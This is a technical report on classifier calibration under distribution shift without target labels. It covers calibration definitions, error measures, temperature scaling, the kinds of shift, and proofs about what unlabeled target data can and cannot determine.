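# Keeping classifier calibration reliable under distribution shift without target labels

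## Calibration, its measures and the kinds of distribution shift

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for a chest X-ray. Most classifiers also give each class a probability. A classifier is calibrated when these probabilities match how often the outcomes occur, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with a probability of 0.8 are correct. Calibration matters when people act on these probabilities. For example, a doctor may order an invasive treatment immediately when a classifier reports a 95% probability of disease. If only 70% of such predictions are correct, about 30% of the patients treated on this basis don't have the disease.

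Calibration is a property of a classifier on a particular data distribution. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy Preserving Recalibration under Domain Shift*, point out that the same classifier can be calibrated on the data it learned from and miscalibrated on the data it meets later. The data can differ because hospitals replace their scanners, diseases spread, or patients vary from city to city. Such differences are called distribution shift. Recalibrating would be fairly easy with new labelled examples, but Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, stress that data arriving after deployment come without labels, and expert annotation is expensive. The problem is to keep probabilities reliable on a target distribution, where the classifier is in use, when all the labels come from a source distribution.

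### Logits, confidence and three meanings of "calibrated"

A neural network with $K$ classes ends by computing $K$ real numbers, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$, one for each class. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$\hat p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability (here 0.67) is its confidence. The formula does not guarantee that predictions with confidence 0.67 are correct 67% of the time, so this has to be checked on data.

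With more than two classes, calibration can be defined in several ways. Here $\hat y$ is the predicted class, $\hat c$ is the confidence and $\hat{\mathbf p}$ is the full vector of probabilities.

- Top-label calibration: $P(Y=\hat y\mid \hat c=c)=c$ for every $c$. Predictions with confidence 0.8 are right 80% of the time.
- Class-wise calibration: $P(Y=k\mid \hat p_k=c)=c$ for every class $k$ and every $c$. This includes classes that the model did not predict.
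- Canonical calibration: $P(Y=k\mid \hat{\mathbf p}=\mathbf q)=q_k$ for every class $k$ and every vector $\mathbf q$.

The probabilities of the less likely classes can matter most. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a system that assigns a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour and a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer. Top-label calibration does not guarantee that the 10% is calibrated, because it covers only the most likely class.

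Canonical calibration implies the other two, neither of which implies the other. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) works out the full set of implications. Canonical calibration is also the hardest to check. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that distinguishing a canonically calibrated classifier from one that is far from canonically calibrated takes a number of samples exponential in the number of classes. Most experiments therefore settle for top-label calibration. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) shows a flaw in this definition with two kinds of patient, *a* and *b*, in equal numbers. The model predicts disease 1 for *a* patients and disease 2 for *b* patients, always with confidence 0.6. It is right for 20% of the *a* patients and all of the *b* patients, which averages to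 60%. The model is therefore perfectly calibrated by the top-label definition, although 0.6 is the wrong confidence for both kinds of patient.

The terminology is inconsistent. Gupta and Ramdas reserve "top-label calibration" for a stricter condition, which must hold separately for each predicted class, and call the condition that most of the literature measures "confidence calibration". This report uses "top-label" in the looser sense given above.

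### Measuring the error

The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $n$ test predictions by confidence into $M$ bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights for bin size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a classifier has sorted 100 X-rays into four diagnoses, and three equal-width bins hold the results:

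| Confidence | Predictions | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1/3 | 10 | 0.30 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.55 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| above 2/3 | 60 | 0.90 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

The ECE is $0.1\times0.10+0.3\times0.05+0.6\times0.15=0.115$. Merging the two lower bins gives a single bin of 40 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.4875 and an accuracy of 0.475, a gap of only 0.0125. The ECE falls to 0.095 even though the classifier has not changed, because its underconfidence in one of the merged bins partly cancels its overconfidence in the other.

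This cancellation happens inside every bin. Kumar and colleagues proved that, given unlimited data, the binned calibration error is never larger than the true error and can be much smaller. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, they measured an error of about 0.02 with 15 bins for a recalibrated network whose true error was at least twice that.

Small samples instead inflate the measured error. Accuracy in a bin with ten examples is noisy, and because the formula takes absolute values, the noise adds up across bins. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model, drew 200 examples at a time and computed the error with 15 equal-width bins. Over a million repetitions, the measured error was systematically large even though the true error was zero. Bins with equal numbers of examples reduced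 the bias. Choosing a recalibration method by the usual binned error gave the same choice as their best estimate of the true error for only three of ten image classifiers, compared with seven for an estimator they designed.

In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared checkpoints of one network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They found that the relation between calibration error and predictive quality reversed between 5 bins and 2,000. They attribute this to models being able to lower their expected ECE on a finite test set by reporting something other than the true probabilities. For class-wise calibration, squaring the error in each bin instead of taking its absolute value removes the incentive to do so and makes the rankings more stable. *V-ECE* (2026) describes another estimator, which uses a learned recalibration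 function. For absolute errors, its estimate is unbiased as long as the function correctly identifies whether the reported probability is too high or too low. All of these measures need labels, and labelled target sets for testing are often small. A difference of a percentage point between two methods on a few hundred patients from a new hospital is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

ECE has a deeper problem that no estimator can fix, which is that a perfectly calibrated model can be useless. In Kumar and colleagues' example, half the pictures are of dogs and half are of cats, so a model that answers "0.5" to every picture is perfectly calibrated. The same is true of any model that ignores its input and reports the base rates, the overall proportions of the classes. A method can therefore beat other methods on ECE under shift by flattening every prediction.

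Two older measures penalise this. With $y_{ik}=1$ if example $i$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) are

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\hat p_{ik}-y_{ik})^2,\qquad \mathrm{NLL}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \hat p_{i,y_i}$$

The NLL uses only $\hat p_{i,y_i}$, the model's probability for the correct class of example $i$. For the probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 from above, the Brier score is 0.18 and the NLL 0.41 if the first class is correct; if the third is, they are 1.33 and 2.41. (Some authors divide the Brier score by $K$, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.) Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. Neither needs bins.

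*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard decomposition of the Brier score as uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. Uncertainty depends only on the class proportions. Resolution measures how much information the predictions add beyond the base rates, and reliability is the calibration error. The dogs-and-cats model's reliability and resolution terms are both zero, so it scores 0.5, while a perfect classifier scores 0.

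Proper scores such as the Brier score and NLL mix calibration with accuracy. When a shift makes images harder to recognise, the Brier score usually worsens even if confidence falls exactly as much as accuracy. Ovadia and colleagues add that the Brier score reacts little to the probabilities of rare events, while NLL can overweight them. An example whose true class got a probability of 0.0001 adds 9.2 to the NLL sum but at most 2 to the Brier sum. Reporting ECE alongside a proper score is more informative than reporting either alone.

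### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

Post-hoc recalibration adjusts the probabilities of a finished classifier and leaves its weights alone. Temperature scaling, the best-known method, comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They had found that the deep networks of the time were markedly overconfident. On CIFAR-100 a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, against 4.9% for a five-layer design from the 1990s. Their remedy divides all logits by one positive number, the temperature $T$:

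$$\hat p_k(T)=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. With $T=2$, the logits 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.51 instead of 0.67. Dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order, so the predicted class and the accuracy do not change.

One chooses the $T$ that minimises the NLL on labelled source data held out from training. Luo and colleagues prove that the likelihood has a single peak as a function of $T$, so the search is easy. Guo and colleagues needed about ten steps and a fraction of a second. The ECE of their 110-layer network fell from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet fell from 5.5% to 1.9%. More flexible corrections generally did no better. One that multiplied the logits by a full matrix overfitted the held-out data and raised the 110-layer network's ECE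 to 25.5%.

Those results assume, as Guo and colleagues state, that the held-out and test data come from one distribution. Ovadia and colleagues later found that a temperature fitted on source data becomes less useful as the test data shift. Temperature scaling is still the default, and Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, describes it as the most widely deployed post-hoc method for neural networks. Dogah notes that it also assumes every input has exactly one correct label. The study used images and sentence pairs that dozens of people had labelled, often differently. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, a temperature fitted to single labels gave a worse Brier score against the spread of human answers than one fitted to that spread. The average difference was only 0.003 for images but 0.079 for language.

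Isotonic regression is the non-parametric alternative. It learns a step function from reported to corrected probability by minimising squared error on held-out data, and requires only that the function never decrease. It can fit corrections that temperature scaling cannot, but has to estimate more from the same data. In Guo and colleagues' tests, it left the 110-layer network with a calibration error of 5.0%, though it beat temperature scaling on film-review sentiment. With many classes, the usual method fits one function for each class against the rest and rescales the results to sum to one, which can change the predicted class.

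### Covariate, label and conditional shift

Let $p$ denote source probabilities and $q$ target probabilities. The right correction for a classifier depends on which part of the distribution has changed.

Under covariate shift the distribution of inputs changes, $q(x)\neq p(x)$, but a given input still has the same chance of each label, $q(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x)$. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives the example of a hospital that updates its diagnostic screening, after which laboratory values the model relied on become less common and others more common. The importance weight of an input is the ratio of its target density to its source density, $w(x)=q(x)/p(x)$.

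Covariate shift alone can break top-label calibration. In Gupta and Ramdas's example, if the share of *a* patients rises from 50% to 80% and everything else stays the same, predictions with confidence 0.6 are right $0.8\times0.2+0.2\times1.0=36\%$ of the time. The importance weights are 1.6 for *a* patients and 0.4 for *b* patients, and knowing them is enough to compute the 36% from source labels.

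Label shift is a change in the class proportions, $q(y)\neq p(y)$, while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, $q(x\mid y)=p(x\mid y)$. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) describe a pneumonia detector that was trained on data with 0.1% positive cases but flags 5% of patients in January. An outbreak has made the disease more common, but it looks the same on an X-ray. A finding that is ten times as frequent in patients with pneumonia as in those without implies a 1% chance of pneumonia at a prevalence of 0.1%, but a 34% chance at a prevalence of 5%. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* identifies differing prevalence as the most obvious difference between hospitals, and one that especially affects calibration.

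Conditional shift means that the probability of a label given the input changes, $q(y\mid x)\neq p(y\mid x)$. Label shift also changes this probability, as the pneumonia figures show, but the new class proportions fully determine that change. Here, "conditional shift" refers only to changes that the class proportions do not explain. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of certain hazy patches on a chest X-ray, which a radiologist might have attributed to bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and to COVID-19 afterwards, so that the same image now has a different label. Definitions vary across the literature; many authors call this "concept shift", and *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses "conditional shift" for a change in $p(x\mid y)$.

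Real shifts usually combine several kinds. Castro and colleagues describe a model trained on high-resolution brain scans of mostly older patients and then used in clinics with weaker scanners and a different age mix, so both the image quality and the frequency of each tumour type change. It is sometimes possible to tell such changes apart. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) presents a procedure that estimates the new class proportions, adjusts for them and tests whether source and target still differ. If they do, the images themselves must have changed.

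### What a method may have to work with

Very little information from target labels can be enough to choose a good temperature. Luo and colleagues choose the temperature at which average confidence equals overall accuracy, so a hospital needs to share only those two numbers. Without privacy constraints, this worked about as well as fitting to the full labelled set. When there are no target labels, even the accuracy is unknown. Researchers can then use the oracle temperature, the one target labels would give, only to evaluate methods, which differ in what they use in its place.

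Some methods have an unlabeled target set, such as scans from a new hospital without the diagnoses. Lipton and colleagues work in this setting and note that the task is impossible without some assumption about how the distribution has changed. The unlabeled inputs can help estimate importance weights under covariate shift and the new class proportions under label shift.

Other methods use no target data but have labelled data from several source domains, such as hospitals or regions. They can measure how calibration varies across these domains and look for a classifier or correction that works in all of them. This relies on the target differing from the sources in much the same way as the sources differ from each other. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) write in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that one such method, which learns to predict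 a temperature from the domain, needs domains that reliably capture future shifts. They call that assumption highly impractical.

In the most limited setting, the only data from the task is a single labelled source. A method may then distort the held-out images before fitting the temperature, or lower the confidence for inputs far from the training data. Some methods add images unrelated to the task. Roschewitz and colleagues observe that distorting images helps only to the extent that the distortions resemble the eventual shift.

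## Theory: why a temperature fitted on source data can be wrong on target data

Temperature scaling uses source labels to fit one number, the temperature. This corrects the relation between logits and accuracy on the source, and it is wrong wherever that relation differs. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), for example, a model's ECE on cloudy satellite images was 0.403 with a temperature fitted on clear ones, compared with 0.400 without temperature scaling. Two examples small enough to solve by hand show how this happens, one where the label probabilities for a given input change (conditional shift) and one where only the distribution of inputs changes (covariate shift).

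### Two Gaussian classes

Suppose a blood test gives a single number $x$, and half of the patients who take it are sick. The values of sick patients follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean $m$, those of healthy patients follow one with mean $-m$, and both have variance $v$. Because the classes are equally large, the log-odds of disease are the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities:

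$$t=\log\frac{e^{-(x-m)^2/2v}}{e^{-(x+m)^2/2v}}=\frac{2mx}{v}$$

The probability of disease is $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, the softmax output for two classes whose logits differ by $t$. If the classifier has learned this formula exactly, it is calibrated on the source, and the temperature fitted there is 1.

On the target, the means are $\pm m'$ and the variance is $v'$. The true log-odds become

$$\frac{2m'x}{v'}=kt,\qquad k=\frac{m'}{m}\cdot\frac{v}{v'}$$

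The classifier still outputs $\sigma(t)$, but the correct probability is now $\sigma(kt)$. Dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ gives $\sigma(t/T)$, so setting $T=1/k$ corrects every predicted probability.

If $m=m'=v=1$ and a less precise laboratory doubles the variance, then $v'=2$ and $k=1/2$. A patient with $x=1$ has $t=2$. For such patients, the classifier reports a probability of 0.88 but is right 73% of the time. A temperature of 2 lowers the reported probability to 0.73. The last column of the table shows the opposite case, a more precise laboratory that halves the variance.

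| $x$ | Reported confidence | Accuracy if $v'=2$ | Accuracy if $v'=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.88 | above 0.99 |

With the better equipment, $k$ is 2, so the classifier is underconfident throughout and the correct temperature is 0.5. The classifier is underconfident whenever $k$ is above 1, meaning the ratio of mean to variance is larger on the target than on the source. Each value of $x$ is then stronger evidence about the class than it was on the source.

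A classifier's mean confidence can rise on new data even when its accuracy falls. On the source data, accuracy and mean confidence are both 84%. At the noisier laboratory, accuracy falls to 76% but mean confidence rises to 86%, because the extra noise pushes more values far from zero, where the classifier is most confident.

A large shift can also leave calibration intact. If $m$ and $v$ both double, $k$ stays at 1. Accuracy rises from 84% to 92%, and the classifier remains perfectly calibrated because each value of $x$ still corresponds to the same probability of disease.

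### The calibration slope of a graph neural network

The same algebra gives a formula for graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations, using the features of each node's neighbours. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (Bahi, 2026) analyses a simple version that averages the neighbours' features and passes the result to a linear classifier.

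There are two equally large classes. Along the direction that separates them, a node's feature is $+r$ or $-r$, depending on its class, plus Gaussian noise with variance $s^2$. A fraction $h$ of the links, called the homophily, join nodes of the same class. For a node with $d$ neighbours, the average of the neighbours' features has mean $\pm(2h-1)r$, because neighbours from the other class shift it toward that class's mean. The variance of this average is $(4h(1-h)r^2+s^2)/d$. The first term comes from randomness in the neighbours' classes and the second from noise in their features.

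These are two Gaussian classes with opposite means and equal variance, so the earlier formula for $k$ applies. With $h_s$ and $h_t$ for source and target homophily and $\rho=r^2/s^2$ for the strength of the signal, it becomes

$$\kappa=\frac{(2h_t-1)\,\bigl(1+4h_s(1-h_s)\rho\bigr)}{(2h_s-1)\,\bigl(1+4h_t(1-h_t)\rho\bigr)}$$

Bahi calls $\kappa$ the calibration slope. Under the theorem, a prediction reported with confidence $\sigma(t)$ is right with probability $\sigma(\kappa t)$, so the best temperature is $1/\kappa$. With $\rho=1$ and a source homophily of 0.8, a target homophily of 0.6 gives a slope of 0.28 and a best temperature of 3.6. A prediction reported with confidence 0.88 is then right only 64% of the time. If target homophily is 0.9 instead, the slope is 1.61 and the same prediction is right 96% of the time.

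The proof assumes Gaussian features, the same homophily throughout each graph, and many neighbours per node, though in simulations about 20 were enough. It also assumes a linear classifier that has found the best direction, has no bias term and is calibrated on the source. The slope is independent of the number of neighbours, as Bahi describes it, only because the proof uses the same $d$ for source and target. If every target node had twice as many neighbours and nothing else changed, the variance would halve and the slope would be 2. The temperature $1/\kappa$ is undefined at a target homophily of one half, where the slope is zero and the averaged features carry no information about the class. Below one half the slope is negative, so the classifier is wrong more often than right, and no positive temperature can change its predictions.

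The formula is accurate when its assumptions hold. Across a grid of simulated graphs, the predicted temperatures differed from the oracle temperatures by 0.11 on average. Bahi then added noise to the features of five real networks, which depart from the theory in several ways and have up to 18 classes. A single oracle temperature reduced the ECE to between 0.007 and 0.024 on all five. On one of them, the ECE was 0.145 without any correction, 0.206 with the temperature fitted on source data and 0.022 with the oracle temperature. Finding the oracle temperature requires target labels, so the label-free method that Bahi builds on the slope has to estimate it another way.

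### Inputs that share a confidence but not an accuracy

A change in the mix of inputs can be enough to break calibration, as in Gupta and Ramdas's example of two kinds of patient. Suppose a classifier reports 0.8 confidence for two kinds of X-ray, easy ones that it gets right 90% of the time and hard ones that it gets right 60% of the time. If the source hospital has two easy images for every hard one at this confidence, accuracy is $(2\times0.9+0.6)/3=0.8$ and the classifier is calibrated. At a target hospital with one easy image for every two hard ones, accuracy is $(0.9+2\times0.6)/3=0.7$, so the classifier is overconfident. At a third hospital with four easy images for every hard one, accuracy is 0.84 and the classifier is underconfident.

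Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, studied the grouping loss, a measure of this hidden variety. For the Brier score, it is the variance of the true probability among inputs that receive the same reported probability. They estimated a lower bound on it for 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They found little or none on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but most of the networks had a substantial amount on paintings, toys, origami and other renditions of the same objects. Recalibrating with isotonic regression did not remove it. One recalibrated network was calibrated overall but strongly overconfident on one part of the data and underconfident on another, so a change in the proportions of those parts would have made it miscalibrated overall.

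If the classifier gave each input its true probability, no score would mix inputs with different true probabilities. van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, proves that such a classifier stays calibrated under covariate shift, provided that the target contains no inputs outside the range of the source. Giving each input its true probability is a much stronger condition than ordinary calibration, which the X-ray classifier has at the source hospital. van Amsterdam argues that prognosis often involves covariate shift because it predicts outcomes from their causes. For example, a clinic may see older patients without any change in the risk at a given age. Even so, calibration can fail if hospitals also differ in risk factors that the model leaves out.

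Calibration within subgroups is a less demanding safeguard. If the X-ray classifier were calibrated separately on easy and hard images, a change in their proportions would not affect its overall calibration. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves an approximate version of this for classifiers calibrated across a large family of subgroups. How well the guarantee holds on target data depends on how closely that family can represent the importance weights.

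Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, give the exact condition under which covariate shift leaves the accuracy at a given confidence unchanged. Write $a(x)$ for the probability that the prediction for input $x$ is correct, and $\hat c$ for its confidence. For top-label calibration, the expectation consistency condition is

$$\mathbb E_{p}\bigl[a(X)\mid\hat c=c\bigr]=\mathbb E_{q}\bigl[a(X)\mid\hat c=c\bigr]$$

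In words, the inputs that receive confidence $c$ must have the same average chance of a correct prediction in both domains. The input determines the confidence, so the accuracy at confidence $c$ is the average of $a(x)$ over the inputs that receive it. Covariate shift doesn't change $a(x)$, only the distribution of inputs in that average, so the two accuracies are equal exactly when the two averages are. The class-wise and canonical versions replace $a(x)$ with the probability of each class and condition on that class's reported probability or on the whole vector, respectively.

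The X-ray classifier violates the condition at the second hospital, where the average falls from 0.8 to 0.7. It would satisfy the condition at a hospital with completely different patients, as long as the easy and hard images reported at 0.8 stayed in a two-to-one ratio and the other confidence levels were similarly balanced. Matching the overall distributions of source and target inputs is therefore sufficient but not necessary. Dong and colleagues turn the weaker requirement into a training loss.

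In their own example, the input $x$ follows a Gaussian distribution with variance 1, centred at $-0.5$ on the source and at $0.5$ on the target. The true probability of class 1 is $1-|x|/2$, and the classifier outputs $1-x^2/4$. (These are valid probabilities only between $-2$ and 2, so the Gaussians have to be truncated to that range.) At both $x=-1$ and $x=1$, the classifier outputs 0.75 although the true probability is 0.5. The source has more inputs near $-1$ and the target more near 1, but half of the inputs at either point belong to class 1, so an output of 0.75 is equally miscalibrated on source and target. The same holds for every other output, because the true probability is the same at $x$ and $-x$.

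The classifier in this example is miscalibrated, and the shift leaves it exactly as miscalibrated as before, because the condition preserves the accuracy at each confidence. The overall calibration error is also unchanged, but only because the two distributions are mirror images and each reported probability is equally common in both. If the target inputs instead clustered near zero, where the reported and true probabilities almost agree, the average error would shrink even though the error at each confidence stayed the same. A classifier that is calibrated at every confidence on the source has no errors to reweight, so changing how common each confidence is would not affect its average error.

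Covariate shift can make a classifier overconfident or underconfident. Bahi states that it always causes overconfidence, but the shift in that proof is added feature noise. Noise makes a given feature value less informative about the class, so this is a conditional shift in the sense used here. Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, constructed a case where covariate shift caused underconfidence. They trained a small neural network on simulated two-class data and recalibrated it by isotonic regression on the source. Among source inputs with a reported probability between 0.7 and 0.8, 70% to 80% were positive. The target had the same probability of a positive at every input but a different distribution of inputs, and nearly all of its inputs in that band were positive. Recalibrating on the source had also moved some target predictions further from the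 truth. Van Amsterdam's theorem implies that a network that had learned the true probabilities would have avoided this problem.

### When one temperature is enough

A single temperature works in the Gaussian example because the shift multiplies every log-odds by the same $k$. Bahi proves that when the slope is the same for every node, giving individual nodes different temperatures can only worsen the expected NLL, so they can help only if the slope varies.

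Even with Gaussian classes, a common multiplier is a special case. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, derive the general formula. Let the log-odds that the classifier reports have means $m_+$ and $m_-$ and variances $v_+$ and $v_-$ in the two classes, whose proportions are $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$. The true log-odds for a reported value $t$ are $at^2+bt+c$, where

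$$a=\frac1{2v_-}-\frac1{2v_+},\quad b=\frac{m_+}{v_+}-\frac{m_-}{v_-},\quad c=\log\frac{\pi_+\sqrt{v_-}}{\pi_-\sqrt{v_+}}+\frac{m_-^2}{2v_-}-\frac{m_+^2}{2v_+}$$

A temperature can set only $b$, so it is exact only when $a$ and $c$ are zero. Unequal variances make $a$ nonzero. $c$ is generally nonzero when the class proportions are unequal or the means are not equally far from zero, as when a new machine adds a constant to every blood test.

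Suppose the blood test is unchanged but only 20% of the target patients are sick. Then $c=\log(0.2/0.8)=-1.39$. The classifier still reports 0.88 for the predicted class at both $x=1$ and $x=-1$, but its "sick" predictions at $x=1$ are right 65% of the time and its "healthy" predictions at $x=-1$ are right 97% of the time. No temperature can lower the first confidence and raise the second. The oracle temperature is 1, which leaves the predictions unchanged, because the errors cancel exactly when the two kinds of prediction are pooled. Top-label calibration stays perfect while class-wise calibration fails, so an ECE computed from confidence alone would not detect the problem.

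On 104 tabular datasets without shift, Berta and colleagues found that fitting all three coefficients lowered the Brier score by 0.0034 on average, compared with 0.0018 for temperature scaling. Under shift, the extra coefficients are not enough by themselves, because fitting on source labels gives the values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the source, and the target may need different ones.

A single temperature can also fail when groups within the target data shift differently. Suppose half of the target blood tests come from the old equipment, with variance 1, and half from noisier equipment, with variance 2. A prediction reported at 0.88 is right 88% of the time for the first half and 73% for the second, and the logit doesn't show which half a patient belongs to. One temperature cannot correct even the pooled accuracies. At $x=1$ the pooled accuracy is 0.81, which requires a temperature of 1.37.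 The required temperature rises to 1.54 at $x=2$ and 1.77 at $x=3$, because more extreme values are more likely to come from the noisier equipment. Using a separate temperature for each type of equipment would calibrate both halves, provided that someone had recorded which equipment was used and could find both temperatures.

Covariate shift gives no general reason to expect a common multiplier either. In a two-class problem, correcting the X-ray classifier's 0.8 to 0.7 requires a temperature of 1.64. If the images reported at 0.6 were all alike and that probability was correct, the same temperature would lower it to 0.56, making it wrong.

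Overall target accuracy is therefore not enough to find the right temperature in general, although it is in the Gaussian example. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove this for language models that grade answers by giving each a probability of being correct. Two targets can have the same distribution of scores and the same difference from the source in the overall share of correct answers, yet have calibration errors of 0 and 0.5. For example, a grader might give half of the answers a score of 1 and half a score of 0, and always be right on the source. On a target where it is still always right, half of the answers are correct and its calibration error is 0. On another target, where each answer has a 50% chance of being correct whatever its score, half are also correct, but every score is 0.5 away from the true probability.

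## Theory: what unlabeled target data can and cannot determine

The examples so far gave the target's label probabilities in advance. In practice, a method has labeled source data and, at best, unlabeled target inputs. Without further assumptions, these data do not determine whether a classifier is calibrated on the target, however many inputs there are.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to recognise bacterial pneumonia, and a clinic starts using it. The clinic's X-rays follow the same distribution as the hospital's, and the classifier reports bacterial pneumonia with confidence 0.9 on 1,000 of them. In one scenario, nothing else has changed and 900 of these predictions are right. In another, the images are the same, but only 500 of the predictions are right because a new virus causes many of the hazy patches that used to indicate bacterial pneumonia.

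A recalibration method without target labels can use only the hospital's images and diagnoses, the clinic's images and the classifier. These are identical in the two worlds, so the method must replace 0.9 with the same number $r$ in both. The correct number is 0.9 in the stable world and 0.5 in the changed one. Since $|r-0.9|+|r-0.5|\ge 0.4$, the method is off by at least 0.2 in one of them. Choosing $r=0.7$ makes it off by exactly 0.2 in both. Choosing $r$ at random doesn't help, because the same inequality holds on average.

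More X-rays from the clinic would not help either, since the argument holds even if their exact distribution is known. Monitoring the inputs for shift would also fail, because their distribution has not changed. A few labels, however, can distinguish the stable world from the changed one. If a radiologist checks 20 predictions and concludes that the world is stable when at least 15 are right, the chance of a wrong conclusion is about 1% in the stable world and 2% in the changed one.

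### From accuracy to calibration error

Data identify a quantity if it has the same value under every distribution that fits the data and the assumptions. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved a general version of the two-worlds argument for accuracy. They assume that the source distribution $p(x,y)$ and the target input distribution $q(x)$ are fully known, and show that the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is then identified if and only if the assumptions about the shift leave just one possible $q(y\mid x)$.

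If $q(y\mid x)$ can be determined, so can the target error of any classifier, because $q(x)$ and $q(y\mid x)$ together give the whole target distribution. If $q(y\mid x)$ can't be determined, there is some classifier whose target error can't be either. To show this, suppose there are two classes and two versions of the label probabilities, $q_1$ and $q_2$, that both fit the data. Garg and colleagues choose a classifier that predicts class 0 wherever class 1 is more likely under $q_1$ than under $q_2$, and class 1 wherever it is less likely. This classifier has a higher error under $q_1$ than under $q_2$, and there is no way to tell from the data which version is true.

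Their theorem covers only accuracy, but a similar construction works for calibration error. Let $M$ be the set of inputs on which class 1 is more likely under $q_1$ than under $q_2$, with the two versions named so that $M$ has positive probability. Take a classifier that gives class 1 probability $r$ on $M$ and 0 elsewhere, where $r$ is the average probability of class 1 in $M$ under $q_1$.

- Under $q_1$, the classifier is calibrated on $M$. Elsewhere, its error is the average probability of class 1 there.
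- Under $q_2$, $r$ is too high on $M$. Elsewhere, class 1 is at least as likely as under $q_1$, so the error there is at least as large.

The calibration error is therefore larger under $q_2$, even though the data are the same. If only one $q(y\mid x)$ is possible, it determines every classifier's calibration error, just as it determines accuracy.

Both proofs choose a classifier to suit the two versions. A given classifier's calibration depends only on its accuracy at each confidence level, which can stay the same even when $q(y\mid x)$ changes. Unlabeled images cannot confirm that it has stayed the same, so this remains an assumption about the target labels.

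A method can work well on many datasets even if its assumptions are unstated. Garg and colleagues also built an estimator of target accuracy, which they tested on shifted versions of ImageNet and on images of unfamiliar subtypes of known classes. For one network, the estimator's average error was 0.8 percentage points on natural variants of ImageNet but 18 points on unfamiliar subtypes of non-living objects.

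### Covariate shift: the same labels for the same inputs

Covariate shift makes $q(y\mid x)$ equal to $p(y\mid x)$, which the source labels reveal wherever there are source inputs. With the importance weight $w(x)=q(x)/p(x)$, the target accuracy at confidence $c$ is an average over source data:

$$P_q(Y=\hat y\mid\hat c=c)=\frac{\mathbb E_p\bigl[w(X)\,\mathbf 1\{Y=\hat y\}\mid\hat c=c\bigr]}{\mathbb E_p\bigl[w(X)\mid\hat c=c\bigr]}$$

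Here $\mathbf 1\{Y=\hat y\}$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. Pampari and Ermon and others recalibrate with estimates of these weights.

The formula requires source data wherever the target has inputs, which Tasche (2026) calls a rather strong condition in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*. Suppose 10% of the clinic's 0.9 predictions are for children, whom the hospital never treated, and 90% of those for adults are right. The accuracy for children could range from 0 to 1, so the overall accuracy could be anywhere from 0.81 to 0.91.

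Unlabeled inputs can in principle show whether the source covers the target, but they can never show whether the label probabilities have stayed the same. If the source does cover the target, pairing the target inputs with the source's label probabilities always produces a distribution that fits the unlabeled data. At the noisier laboratory from the blood-test example, predictions reported at 0.88 were right only 73% of the time, yet the laboratory's unlabeled test values are compatible with covariate shift, under which the classifier would need no correction.

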